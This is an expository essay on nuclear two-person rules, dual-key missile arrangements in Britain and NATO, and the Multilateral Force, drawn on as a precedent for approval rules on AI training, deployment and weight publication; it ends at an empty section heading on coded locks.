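# Two-person rules and multi-key authorization: nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI release decisions

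## Irreversible actions and rules that need more than one approval

A multi-key rule blocks an action until at least two people or organisations have agreed to it or taken part in it. For example, a bank vault may open only when two employees each enter half of the combination. Nuclear-armed states have built the most elaborate such rules. In the United States, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, two officers must turn their launch keys together, and coded locks keep many weapons unusable until a higher command sends the code. These rules bind the people who guard the weapons and carry out orders, but not the president, who alone can order nuclear use and needs no one's consent.

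The comparison with artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent. Companies now decide whether to train a more capable model, use it themselves or release it to others, and some of those decisions are hard or impossible to reverse. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that Jason Matheny, a former White House national-security official, called for a "permissive action link for AI", after the coded lock on nuclear weapons, but they think the two technologies are more different than alike.

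### Why approval has to come first

Most control over organisations works by correcting errors after they happen. An auditor finds a false payment and the bank reverses it, or a manufacturer recalls a faulty car. People tolerate some errors under such a system because the damage done before the repair is bearable. When the damage can't be repaired, or happens before anyone can respond, the only control left is one applied before the action. Requiring a second approval takes time and will sometimes block an action that should have gone ahead. These drawbacks may be too great for a routine payment, but they seem small for a missile launch.

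The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) contrasts missiles with bombers, which can be recalled. A bomber crew that takes off on a warning can turn back if the warning proves false. Nobody can recall or re-target a missile after launch, and US missiles have no self-destruct mechanism. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, so the country that launched it could learn of the error during the flight and still be unable to stop it.

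Whether a launched missile can be stopped is partly a matter of design. Engineers fit missiles for test flights with explosives so that a safety officer can destroy one that strays. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) found no such device on nuclear-armed missiles. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that each would make every effort to destroy its weapon or render it harmless after an accidental or unauthorized launch. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* reproduces a passage in which the journalist Eric Schlosser explains why Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, did not want the devices: the Soviets might find a way to detonate every missile in mid-flight. Frankel thought that random codes that change regularly, and a receiver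 that accepts only a few tries, would keep an enemy's chance of guessing right far below one in a million. He admitted that no general principle could reduce the chance of espionage to zero.

### The always/never dilemma

The dispute over in-flight destruction is one instance of a wider problem. According to War on the Rocks, its usual name, the always/never dilemma, comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studied civilian control over US nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that political leaders demanded that nuclear weapons always be available for use, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without proper authorization. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, calls the same pair of demands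 the "always/never rule". Feaver and Geers stress that many measures that serve one demand put the other at risk, a conflict that the word "rule" obscures. They add a third demand, for far stricter civilian control than over conventional arms, which can make the conflict worse.

Nuclear forces may act without a valid order, or they may fail to act on one. Requiring a second key makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer would wrongly turn a key once in a hundred occasions and would wrongly fail to turn it on one valid order in a hundred. If two officers must both turn their keys, and they err independently, the probability of a wrong launch is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. A valid order fails if either officer fails to turn a key, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or almost two in a hundred. The second key therefore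 makes wrong launches a hundred times rarer and almost doubles the failures to launch. That is a very good trade-off, but it depends on the officers erring independently. If one forged message would fool both, the second key does almost nothing against forgery.

Real nuclear forces face the same trade-off in messier forms. From 1961 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. This served the "always" half and kept the decision open, since a crew in the air can still turn back. But it put live weapons into aircraft that sometimes crashed. In 1968 one came down near Thule in Greenland with four bombs aboard. Their conventional explosive detonated and scattered plutonium, and the United States ended the practice that year. Predelegation, in which presidents gave some commanders advance permission to use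 nuclear weapons under stated conditions, also increased readiness while adding risk. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with such permission must also hold everything needed to make an unauthorized order look genuine.

The US military quantifies "never" and "always" separately. The four surety standards in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) all concern "never". They require measures to prevent deliberate launch without orders, inadvertent launch, security lapses, and a nuclear yield in an accident. The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. For "always", the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reports that US Strategic Command,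 which is in charge of the nuclear forces, plans using the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step to carry it out.

Air Force safeguards for nuclear software are biased toward making a launch easier to stop than to start, according to the Arms Control Association. But General Lee Butler, a former head of Strategic Air Command quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Both can be right, since the first account concerns machinery and the second concerns a leader with at most twelve minutes to decide. In two false alarms, staff at US warning centres reportedly lost their posts because they took eight minutes to sort out confusing data, when the timetable allows three or four.

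The dilemma does not cover mistaken launches, the case that worried Butler. The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes an unauthorized launch, which someone carries out deliberately without a presidential order, from an accidental one, which results from a system error, and a mistaken one, which the president orders in response to a false warning. The first two violate "never". In a mistaken launch, the order is valid, the crews obey it, the weapons work, and the result is a catastrophe. This violates neither "always" nor "never", because both standards concern obedience to a valid order, not whether the order was right.

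### Four things that "two keys" can mean

People who recommend "two keys" for AI may mean quite different safeguards. In nuclear practice, the phrase can refer to a second person who watches, one who acts, one who judges whether the action is right, or a code that someone else holds.

Under the two-person rule, the Department of Defense requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a US nuclear weapon. Each must know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. On most days the second person only watches, but a competent witness can catch sabotage or a mistake, such as a tired technician using the wrong cable.

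Turning a launch key requires the second person to act, not just watch as a witness would. The two officers in a land-based missile crew must turn their keys at the same time, so either one can stop that crew from launching by doing nothing, although another crew may still launch the missiles. Refusing to turn a key takes much less courage than intervening, which a witness who disapproved would have to do.

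Codes guard against the possibility that both people conspire. US missile crews, on land and in submarines, need a code from outside before they can launch. A permissive action link applies the same idea to the weapon system itself, as a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The people who have the weapon therefore can't use it without a code that others hold, however many of them conspire.

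Judgment is the scarcest of these safeguards in the US nuclear system. In *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle explains why launch crews cannot exercise it. An officer in an underground bunker has effectively no information about why an order was given, and presumes that orders through the chain of command are lawful. The crew authenticates the order by checking that it comes from the person entitled to give it. Senior officers at the command centre know more. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that these officers should ask for more information if a president called without evident cause, and that they would have to refuse an illegal order. But the law does not require the president to consult any of them, and Knight-Boyle concludes that this protection depends on fallible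 people.

An AI company that copied the two-key launch system would therefore have two employees confirm that the chief executive had ordered the release. This would help protect against a rogue engineer or a stolen password, but it would not check whether the model was safe to release, which is what most people who call for a second approval want.

### How far AI decisions can be undone

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train it by having computers repeatedly adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. In internal deployment, the developer itself uses the model, before or without releasing it to customers. In a hosted release, customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers, while the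 weights stay on those servers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model.

The table lists these decisions from easiest to hardest to undo. This order applies if the developer keeps control of the weights until it chooses to publish them.

| Decision | What the developer can still do afterwards | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Stop the run and delete the weights | The spending, and anything the model did to outside systems during training |
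| Internal deployment | Switch the model off | Faults in work that staff have already built on, if nobody finds them |
| Hosted release | Withdraw access or restrict what the model will answer | Harm that users have already done with its answers |
| Publication of weights | Stop offering the download | The spread of copies |

Only the last row resembles a missile launch. Klyman and Piliero write that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its widespread use. Safety restrictions inside the model do not help much, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove them by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on new data. Klyman and Piliero also apply this concern to companies that keep their weights private. It seems weaker there, because a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can inspect the data and end the service.

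Theft undermines the whole ranking. If a thief copies the weights after training, the effect is the same as publishing them, except that nobody approved it and the developer may not know. So the less dramatic two-key rules, which require a witness or a code that someone else holds, may matter even for a model that its developer never means to release.

The ranking also doesn't directly determine where to require approval. Publication seems to need the strictest rule because nobody can reverse it, but Klyman and Piliero's account of the technology also supports a rule at the training stage. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few actors have and governments can restrict. Once the model exists, Klyman and Piliero consider it next to impossible to prevent misuse or spread. Training may therefore be the last decision that outsiders are well placed to control,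 even if it is the easiest to undo.

Wrongly refusing to act also has different consequences in the two cases. A country that fails to launch on a valid order during an attack may lose the missiles in their silos and have no later chance to launch them. A company that wrongly holds back a model loses revenue, leaves its customers without a useful tool, and may let a rival release first. But it can usually release the model next month, whereas it can't retract published weights. On this point, the case for a second approval looks stronger for publishing weights than for nuclear retaliation, though the harm from a published model is also far less certain than the harm from a warhead.

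How much AI developers and governments can learn from nuclear practice depends on how well the nuclear rules have worked and which of the conditions behind them AI decisions share. No unauthorized, accidental or mistaken launch has happened, and the Union of Concerned Scientists accepts this as a sign that the safeguards work fairly well. But it also notes that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 before the Challenger disaster, and that the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The conditions behind the nuclear rules include a weapon that guards can keep in sight, an order with one lawful source, and a definite moment when the act becomes final.

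## The two-person rule

Anyone who repairs, moves or guards a nuclear weapon has a chance to damage or tamper with it. The two-person rule, which the US Air Force calls the two-person concept, is meant to deny that chance to anyone acting alone. Most of the rule's details concern who qualifies as the second person.

### Who counts as the other person

The U.S. Air Force sets out the two-person rule in *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (Air Force Instruction 91-104, 2013). The rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from performing an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a certified critical component, such as a missile's guidance set. Each unit identifies its no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task.

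Each member of a two-person team must meet five conditions. They must know what the task requires, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and be assigned to perform the task. They must also be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duties, and be trained in nuclear surety, the military's term for safety, security and control together.

A general with every security clearance but no knowledge of the wiring doesn't qualify as the second person when a technician opens a panel. The guard who controls entry to the zone can't pair up with someone inside it, and two people whose reliability certificates are still provisional can't form a team. A specialist who doesn't qualify may come in to do a particular job only if a full team escorts them, so the job takes at least three people. If one team member sees the other do something wrong, they must take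 immediate steps to stop it and report it to a supervisor.

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. The Department of the Air Force defines opportunity as having enough time and being close enough to tamper. Losing sight of a colleague is therefore not always a violation. For example, someone may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the remaining team of two knows where that person is. The rule can be set aside in an emergency that threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, but not in a war exercise.

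Anyone who detects a violation must report it. Whenever two-person control of a critical component has lapsed, the unit must also repeat the checks that certify the component for use, to establish whether it is still sound. Under the 2013 instruction, military personnel who break the team rules or fail to report a violation breach Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes disobeying a regulation an offence.

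In March 2020 the Department of the Air Force replaced Instruction 91-104 with a chapter of a longer document, Instruction 91-101, which it amended in April 2022. *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026), issued in February by Spangdahlem Air Base, a US base in Germany, still directs units to that chapter. The five conditions are almost unchanged, but the stated purpose is more modest and better matches what a witness can realistically achieve. The 2013 text was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do wrong, while the current text is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" to do so.

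### Where the rule came from

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, traces two-person control to the protection of money and valuables, about a century before nuclear weapons had any such rule. Films, however, have taught people to associate it with missile crews turning their keys.

In 1855 a British railway carried gold from London to the coast in safes with two locks that took different keys. The company kept keys in London and at the port of Folkestone so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Thieves stole some of the gold anyway. An employee had given them a wax impression of one key, and the gang's leader had made an impression of the other key, which railway staff kept in an unlocked cupboard.

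American banks later made the practice routine, largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present when staff opened and closed vaults. The committee complained that attendants often handled both keys to a customer's safe deposit box, sometimes with the customer out of sight, which would make it hard for a bank to answer a claim for missing property. By 1914 one company could tell a court that its boxes opened only when the customer's key and its own were used together.

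The customer and the company that hold the keys to a safe deposit box have opposed interests, so they have little reason to conspire. By contrast, two airmen in the same squadron who jointly control a nuclear weapon share a commander, their training and often their working hours, and they may be friends.

Pedersen found no documents between 1914 and 1962. The earliest nuclear document he cites, a memorandum President Kennedy issued in June 1962, was mainly about coded locks, although an attachment listed "an individual psychotic" among the dangers. A 1979 report for a Navy weapons centre does mention a "two-man rule" for access to nuclear material. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (1993) replaced an August 1992 regulation, so the written rule may be older than the surviving public copies.

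Pedersen's theory is that other industries copied the banks, but he has no document showing that they did. Bankers and weapons officers could easily have arrived at the same rule separately, since both had to trust employees with things that one dishonest person could misuse.

The two-person rule is now common. Casinos have staff from separate departments agree on a count of cash, and drug manufacturers don't let an employee enter a vault of controlled ingredients alone. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft into the French Alps. Within days, Canadian and US regulators required airlines to keep two people in the cockpit.

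### Why the rule depends on screening

The two-person rule gives no protection if both members of a team are willing to do harm, so it matters how often such people get onto teams. The reliability programme, now called the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, is supposed to keep them out, and the Department of the Air Force keeps evaluating people after they start. Commanders and base medical and dental staff all have duties under the programme. The military's similar programme for chemical weapons looks for emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training. According to a 1987 report on Marine Corps chemical munitions that Pedersen quotes, the nuclear requirements were the same.

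Before starting nuclear work, and every 15 months afterwards, each person takes an instructor-led course and a closed-book test of at least 20 questions. The pass mark is 80 per cent, and anyone who scores lower must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work.

Trustworthiness is much harder to measure. Lufthansa had rated the Germanwings co-pilot "100 percent fit" for duty in its records. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI suspected of posting the anthrax that killed five people in 2001, had passed a reliability programme. Many employers check the finances of people who handle valuables, but a representative of the credit agency TransUnion told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research linking credit reports to the likelihood of fraud.

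These cases show that screening misses some people, but not how often, because there is no incident to count when screening turns away a would-be saboteur. Repeated evaluation may catch someone who was reliable when hired and has since changed, which a single background check can't do.

### One maintenance visit, step by step

The Department of the Air Force sets out an authorized exception to the two-person rule for maintenance at a launch control centre, a missile crew's underground bunker. One person may guard the entrance alone, and locks, seals and a check with people elsewhere compensate for the absence of a second person.

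The exception applies only after every critical component is out of the centre. The maintenance team arrives with seals issued that day, and no unused seals may stay at the site. When the team first enters, it checks that the outside door of the lift room is secure. A certified person then watches the lift room's other door, which has two combination locks. In one version of the procedure, that person knows one combination and the team knows the other, and no team member may know both. When the team seals the door with a numbered wire loop, it confirms the number with an office elsewhere, and it confirms the number again before breaking the seal.

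Each check is simple. The person at the door can see anyone trying to enter and can't go in alone. The returning team can see if a wire has been cut, and the distant office can tell whether the number matches.

Work on the equipment itself is harder to watch. When two technicians replace an electronic unit, the one watching can see the other pick up the wrong part, skip a line of the checklist or connect the wrong cable. But neither can see a fault inside a sealed unit, and neither is likely to notice an error in the written procedure if both are following it.

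The Air Force uses separate checks, rather than witnesses, to find hidden faults. Staff verify that each critical component works as certified before they install it. They may also fit indicators, such as seals, that show whether someone has opened a component. Some indicators can be read only with special equipment. The people who store the seals don't install them, so an installer can't secretly replace a broken seal from a private supply.

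### Are two people safer than one?

A second person can catch the first one's wrongdoing, but is also one more person with access. Suppose a technician working alone has a small probability *p* of being a saboteur. A pair includes a saboteur with a probability of about 2*p*. If the other member stops the sabotage with probability *d*, the chance of successful sabotage is about 2*p*(1 − *d*), ignoring the much rarer case in which both are saboteurs. This is lower than *p* only if *d* is more than one half. Compared with a technician working alone, adding a partner who would stop nine attempts in ten cuts the risk to a fifth, while adding one who would stop four in ten raises it by a fifth.

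The calculation leaves out deterrence, which strengthens the case for the rule because a saboteur who expects a competent witness may never try. But the calculation does explain why the Air Force insists that the partner understand the task. A partner who doesn't understand it is another person with access and is unlikely to notice sabotage.

European pilots made much the same objection to the two-person cockpit. When one pilot steps out, a cabin crew member usually takes the empty place. According to Pedersen, the European Cockpit Association objected that this person may not know how to fly the aircraft and may have had a less strict background check. European regulators surveyed the industry, and many pilots answered that the rule created more risks than it removed. Pilots made up 86 per cent of the respondents, so the survey is better evidence of their opinion than of the size of either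 risk. In late 2016, the regulators proposed letting each airline decide.

The objection to the two-person rule in biology laboratories is that the second person may be exposed to disease. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2009 that the rule was costly and endangered that person, and that video monitoring could better detect and deter misconduct. It still thought the rule might help against insiders.

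Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a broader case against relying on extra safeguards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on whether more guards make nuclear facilities more secure. He argued that an extra safeguard may not help, and can even increase the danger, for reasons that simply multiplying probabilities leaves out.

One reason is common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. Two robberies in Pedersen's history illustrate this, although neither involved nuclear weapons. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured a flammable liquid over the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination. An employee had told the gang who the guards were. In 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland threatened the families of two bank officials who had keys to a vault and made the officials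 help empty it. Dividing access between two people did not prevent either robbery, because one gang could threaten both people. Screening the guards for honesty would not have helped either, because they gave way only under threat.

Sagan also argued that people take less care when they believe someone else is checking, which he called social shirking. In 2007, for instance, several Air Force teams at Minot failed to notice that they were handling missiles with live nuclear warheads. An organisation may also take greater risks because it trusts the safeguard. A commander who believes a partner will catch every mistake might schedule longer shifts or move weapons more often. Sagan identified ways redundancy can backfire but didn't establish how often each happens.

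Hospitals provide better measurements because nurses check drug doses often. For *Associations between Double-checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to children in one hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 independently. In more than 90% of the required checks, the nurse who had prepared the dose shared information that could influence the second nurse.

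The researchers found no significant link between checking and errors where policy required a double check. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The odds were 29 per cent lower when nurses chose to double-check without being required to, perhaps because a voluntary check is more attentive or because careful nurses are more likely to ask for one. The study included only 36 independent checks, the kind the two-person rule calls for, which was too few to test their effect. It also measured honest mistakes, not sabotage. But it supports Sagan's concern that a required check can become a formality.

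Pedersen describes a system that Potter, Bellovin and Nieh designed to make the check independent. Two administrators must each make the same change to a copy of a computer system before the change takes effect. This is stricter than the usual dual authorization, where one person approves what another has done. In an experiment, the researchers asked users to create a back door, a hidden way into the system, without specifying what kind. No two users built the same one, so the system caught every attempt. It would not have caught two administrators who had agreed on a back door in advance.

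### Engineered controls

*Engineered Safety* (2015), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, gives human checks very little weight. It argues that procedures, which people can get wrong, always fail eventually, so no number of them is enough to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation. It says every chain of safeguards needs at least one engineered control, and preferably two. An engineered control makes an error impossible, shuts the system down before an accident, or raises an alarm that nobody could miss.

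An accident at Sandia shows the appeal of this approach. A worker connected a tank of sulfuric acid to a system for sodium hydroxide, and the two chemicals reacted. Sandia then began trying out couplings that make it impossible to join an acid container to an alkali line, instead of having a colleague check the hose each time.

The Sandia National Laboratories slides are less convincing about second checkers. According to the slides, Joseph Juran, a pioneer of quality control, showed in the 1920s and 1930s that a second inspector adds almost nothing and that three inspectors do worse than one. The slides give no study design or figures, and finding defects on a production line is a different task from watching a colleague for sabotage. The hospital study gives some support to the claim about a second inspector but doesn't address the claim about three.

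Engineered controls also have a weakness that witnesses can help offset. A coupling that prevents an honest mistake may not stop an insider with tools and time, and maintenance sometimes requires people to open the equipment containing the safeguard. During that work, a competent partner protects the hardware, which still keeps the weapon safe if the partner's attention lapses.

The Department of the Air Force combines the two when it stores critical components. One approved method uses a vault inside a no-lone zone, with two locks that no single person can open and motion detectors monitored from a staffed post elsewhere. For some launch equipment, the Air Force goes further with what it calls split-handling. Designers divide a launch function between separate components, which the Air Force keeps apart so that not even a two-person team can access the whole function.

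## Weapons that two governments must agree to use

The United States and several allies have used dual-key arrangements, under which two governments must each act before anyone can use a weapon, so either can block a launch. These arrangements addressed an ally's fear that American missiles might be launched from its territory without its consent, and an American president's fear that the ally might launch them. A US two-person team addresses neither fear, because both members serve the same government.

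### Thor missiles in Britain

One example is Thor, an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the United States stationed 60 Thors in England. The force became operational in 1959, and the last missiles left service in 1963. Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads.

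The agreement signed in February 1958 made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". That wording did not settle who would physically control the missiles. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government for how little it knew about, or controlled, US nuclear operations on British soil. During the negotiations, ministers had asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. Their request led to a real device, a two-key system set out in a draft of January 1958.

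A launch order had to come down two chains of command at once, from Strategic Air Command and from Britain's Air Ministry. The crew needed about 15 minutes to check the equipment and target data, raise the missile, fuel it and switch it to its own power. After authenticated codes arrived, a British officer turned one key to start the launch and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead.

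Britain could therefore raise and fuel its missiles without American help and hold them two minutes from launch. In theory it could also have fired one, but the warhead would have been unarmed. The United States could arm a warhead but had no crew to launch the missile carrying it.

Neither key controlled the steps before a launch. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the head of RAF Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had said he wanted Bomber Command ready to act but not alerted. Twigge and Scott find no evidence that Cross exceeded his authority, because his post allowed him to order that level of alert. American officers at the missile sites must have noticed, but Scott Sagan found no sign that senior leaders in Washington knew.

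The British veto also covered only the 60 Thor missiles, and it gave Britain no say in whether a war began. Kennedy had promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic about Cuba, but the head of the Foreign Office warned that this did not mean Kennedy would consult Britain. The United States then had an estimated 5,000 warheads able to reach the Soviet Union.

### Legal custody and physical custody

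US law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons in peacetime. The first plan for Thor fit this requirement easily, because the warheads would be stored away from the missiles. A British crew acting without permission would then have had to take a warhead from an American store and spend hours getting it ready.

That delay would also have slowed an authorized launch. Thor needed 15 minutes to become operational with its warheads fitted, but would have needed 24 hours if they were stored at its main bases and 57 hours if they were at the Lakenheath airbase. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, which would have made a Thor without its warhead largely useless. From May 1960 the warheads were therefore kept on the missiles, which resolved the always/never dilemma in favor of "always".

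Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, had been warned that if the United States could claim exclusive custody of a weapon because it held one of two firing keys, the ally holding the other key could make the same claim.

Physical possession made the two vetoes unequal. The missiles, crews and bases were British, and only one American serviceman took part in a launch. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto. They think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis, though nothing suggests any crew considered it. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor without the American key. The manufacturer and the US Air Force immediately began correcting the fault in every missile. One former launch officer recalled that looking for ways around the dual-key system was "a game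 we all played", apparently to find its weaknesses.

### What visitors found at NATO bases

In February, a few weeks after President Kennedy took office, the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned him about the "fictional" custody system for American weapons in Europe. Five of its members had recently toured more than 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them as scientific adviser, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001).

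At one airbase Agnew saw American bombs on West German aircraft that could take off at a moment's notice. According to Gizmodo, he told a US guard what to do if the guard suspected misuse: "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". Agnew told this story years later, so the exact words may not be reliable, but the scene closely matches one that a government lawyer recorded in 1962.

The lawyer, J. H. Pender of the State Department, joined an official survey of the bases that April and described it in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a West German airbase he found one American custodian beside each armed aircraft, carrying a pistol that he could use only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A German guard with a machine pistol stood almost next to him. A painted circle around the aircraft marked the no-lone zone. The original plan had been for two Americans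 to watch each other inside the circle. The two-person rule was still in force in 1962, but by then the person watching the American was the German guard, who belonged to the air force that the custodian was supposed to restrain.

Pender's main conclusion was that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already fitted to aircraft and missiles, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. His evidence carries particular weight because his department had defended the arrangements to Congress and so had an interest in a more favorable conclusion. One State Department reviewer had even complained that the committee's members found what many of them hoped to find.

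The change had happened gradually. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* (2020), a reprint of National Security Archive commentary, the State Department had felt confident because American troops kept the weapons in bunkers that only they controlled. Then commanders wanted weapons they could use within minutes, which meant attaching them to allied aircraft and missiles in peacetime.

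The United States deployed Jupiter, a missile similar to Thor, in Italy (30 missiles) and Turkey (15). These missiles came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe instead of a two-government agreement like Britain's. The American officer on duty had more control over the launch than his counterpart at a Thor site, because he wore the keys that allowed the crew to fuel the missiles and prepare them for firing. A separate firing key stayed in a safe until an authenticated order arrived from NATO headquarters.

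But at each site of three missiles, usually only one other American was on duty, patrolling inside the fence to keep the warheads in view. Host-country guards decided who came in. The Americans could reach the warheads only if the host country's crew lowered the missiles, and they would have needed 45 hours to remove all the warheads and fly them out. Pender called American custody of the Jupiters "essentially symbolic". Americans did control access to a storage area at the main base, but it rarely held any warheads and had no equipment to launch them.

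American custody was much more real at the army sites he visited. There the warheads were stored apart from the rockets and guns that would fire them. Americans guarded the inside of the compound and had orders to use their weapons against intruders, so an ally would have had to fight its way in. The same legal requirement applied to the Jupiters, so the difference had little to do with law.

Officials had once defined custody as control of access so strict that taking a weapon without authority would require an act of force. Pender observed drily that a threat, without physical contact, now seemed to be enough force to meet that test. The United States had told the Soviet Union that its custody was "exclusive", a description he found hard to justify.

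A veto is effective only if the government casting it controls something the other government needs and cannot get in time. Britain's veto over Thor met that condition because the Americans had no substitute for the British crews. America's legal title to a warhead did not meet it, because an allied crew could use the warhead without owning it. The American key was an obstacle, but Pender thought a determined crew with enough time could get past it once the officer holding it was out of the way. He expected a commander in a crisis to "throw everything available into the breach", whatever the agreement required.

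None of the visitors reported that an ally had tried to seize a weapon, and the political consequences of doing so would have been enormous. The US government kept the system. In May 1962 officials told the committee that Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962). During the Cuban crisis that October, Kennedy and his advisers still worried that someone might fire the Jupiters in Turkey without authority. By then Agnew had connected the custody problem with a coded switch that Sandia's engineers had shown him. That switch became the permissive action link.

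A coded lock would not restore legal custody. According to OpEdNews, Pender pointed out that an ally could still seize a locked weapon, though it would have much less reason to.

### The Multilateral Force

Dual-key weapons gave some allies a veto over missiles on their own soil but no share in the rest of the American arsenal. Officials in Washington feared that West Germany would eventually want its own bomb, as Britain and France had. In December 1960 Herter offered NATO's ministers an alternative called the Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that several members would own, pay for and run together. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles.

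Sailors from at least three countries would serve on every ship. Mixed crews would have protected physical custody better than the Jupiter arrangement did, because no government could have taken over a ship without overpowering the other countries' sailors. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on the destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* in 1964 and 1965. The ship ran well enough, but the trial could not show how the governments that owned the ships would decide to fire.

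The voting rule mattered more than the ships. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fleet had seven members, and each would independently agree to a launch nine times out of ten when the case for one was good.

| Voting rule | Who could block a launch | Could the fleet fire against US wishes? | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member | No | 48% |
| Simple majority, four of seven | Any four members | Yes | Over 99% |
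| Majority that must include the US | The US, or any four members | No | 90% |

Governments in a real crisis would influence one another, so the percentages show only the direction of the effect. Under a unanimity rule, the most hesitant member can stop the fleet from using its weapons. Under a majority that must include the United States, the other members' votes hardly change the chance of agreement, which is almost exactly the chance that the United States agrees.

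American negotiators proposed that the United States and the other main participants would all have to agree to any launch by the fleet. They had strong reasons to insist on a veto. The Soviet Union would probably respond to a launch by attacking the United States, whichever countries had voted for it. Giving up the veto would also have required a change in the law, which the Joint Committee, already unhappy about the Jupiters, was unlikely to support.

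West German officials, including the defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, favoured moving to majority voting, at least eventually. They had a point that a veto could weaken deterrence, since Soviet leaders would have little reason to fear the fleet if they believed one nervous government could stop it from firing. West Germany was also being asked to pay much of the cost, and a veto alone would give it no way to have the missiles fired in its defence.

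Supporters in the State Department hoped to satisfy both sides with the "European clause", a promise that the United States would reconsider its veto if Western Europe united politically. Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, said in Brussels in November 1963 that an evolution towards European control was "by no means excluded". The promise was too vague to bind anyone, but it alarmed governments that did not want West Germany to gain a path to nuclear weapons.

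Britain was one of them. Harold Wilson, who became prime minister in October 1964, opposed any rule that could one day remove the American veto. He proposed a different force, built mainly from British and American submarines and British bombers, in which both countries would keep a veto. France refused to join either scheme. The Soviet Union objected that the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, and this objection became an obstacle to a treaty against their spread.

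The plan never solved the problem in the table, because no voting rule could give the allies real power to fire and also guarantee that the fleet would never fire against American wishes. With an American veto, the fleet could do nothing that American submarines couldn't already do, and the allies would be paying for a share in a decision that the United States still controlled. The United States could have given up the veto only by letting other governments start a nuclear war on its behalf.

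In December 1964 Johnson, by then president, signed National Security Action Memorandum 322, ordering officials to stop pressing the allies to join. Without American pressure the plan had too few committed supporters, and it faded over the next two years. NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966 instead. Its members discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons, but membership gave West Germany no power to fire them.

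## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

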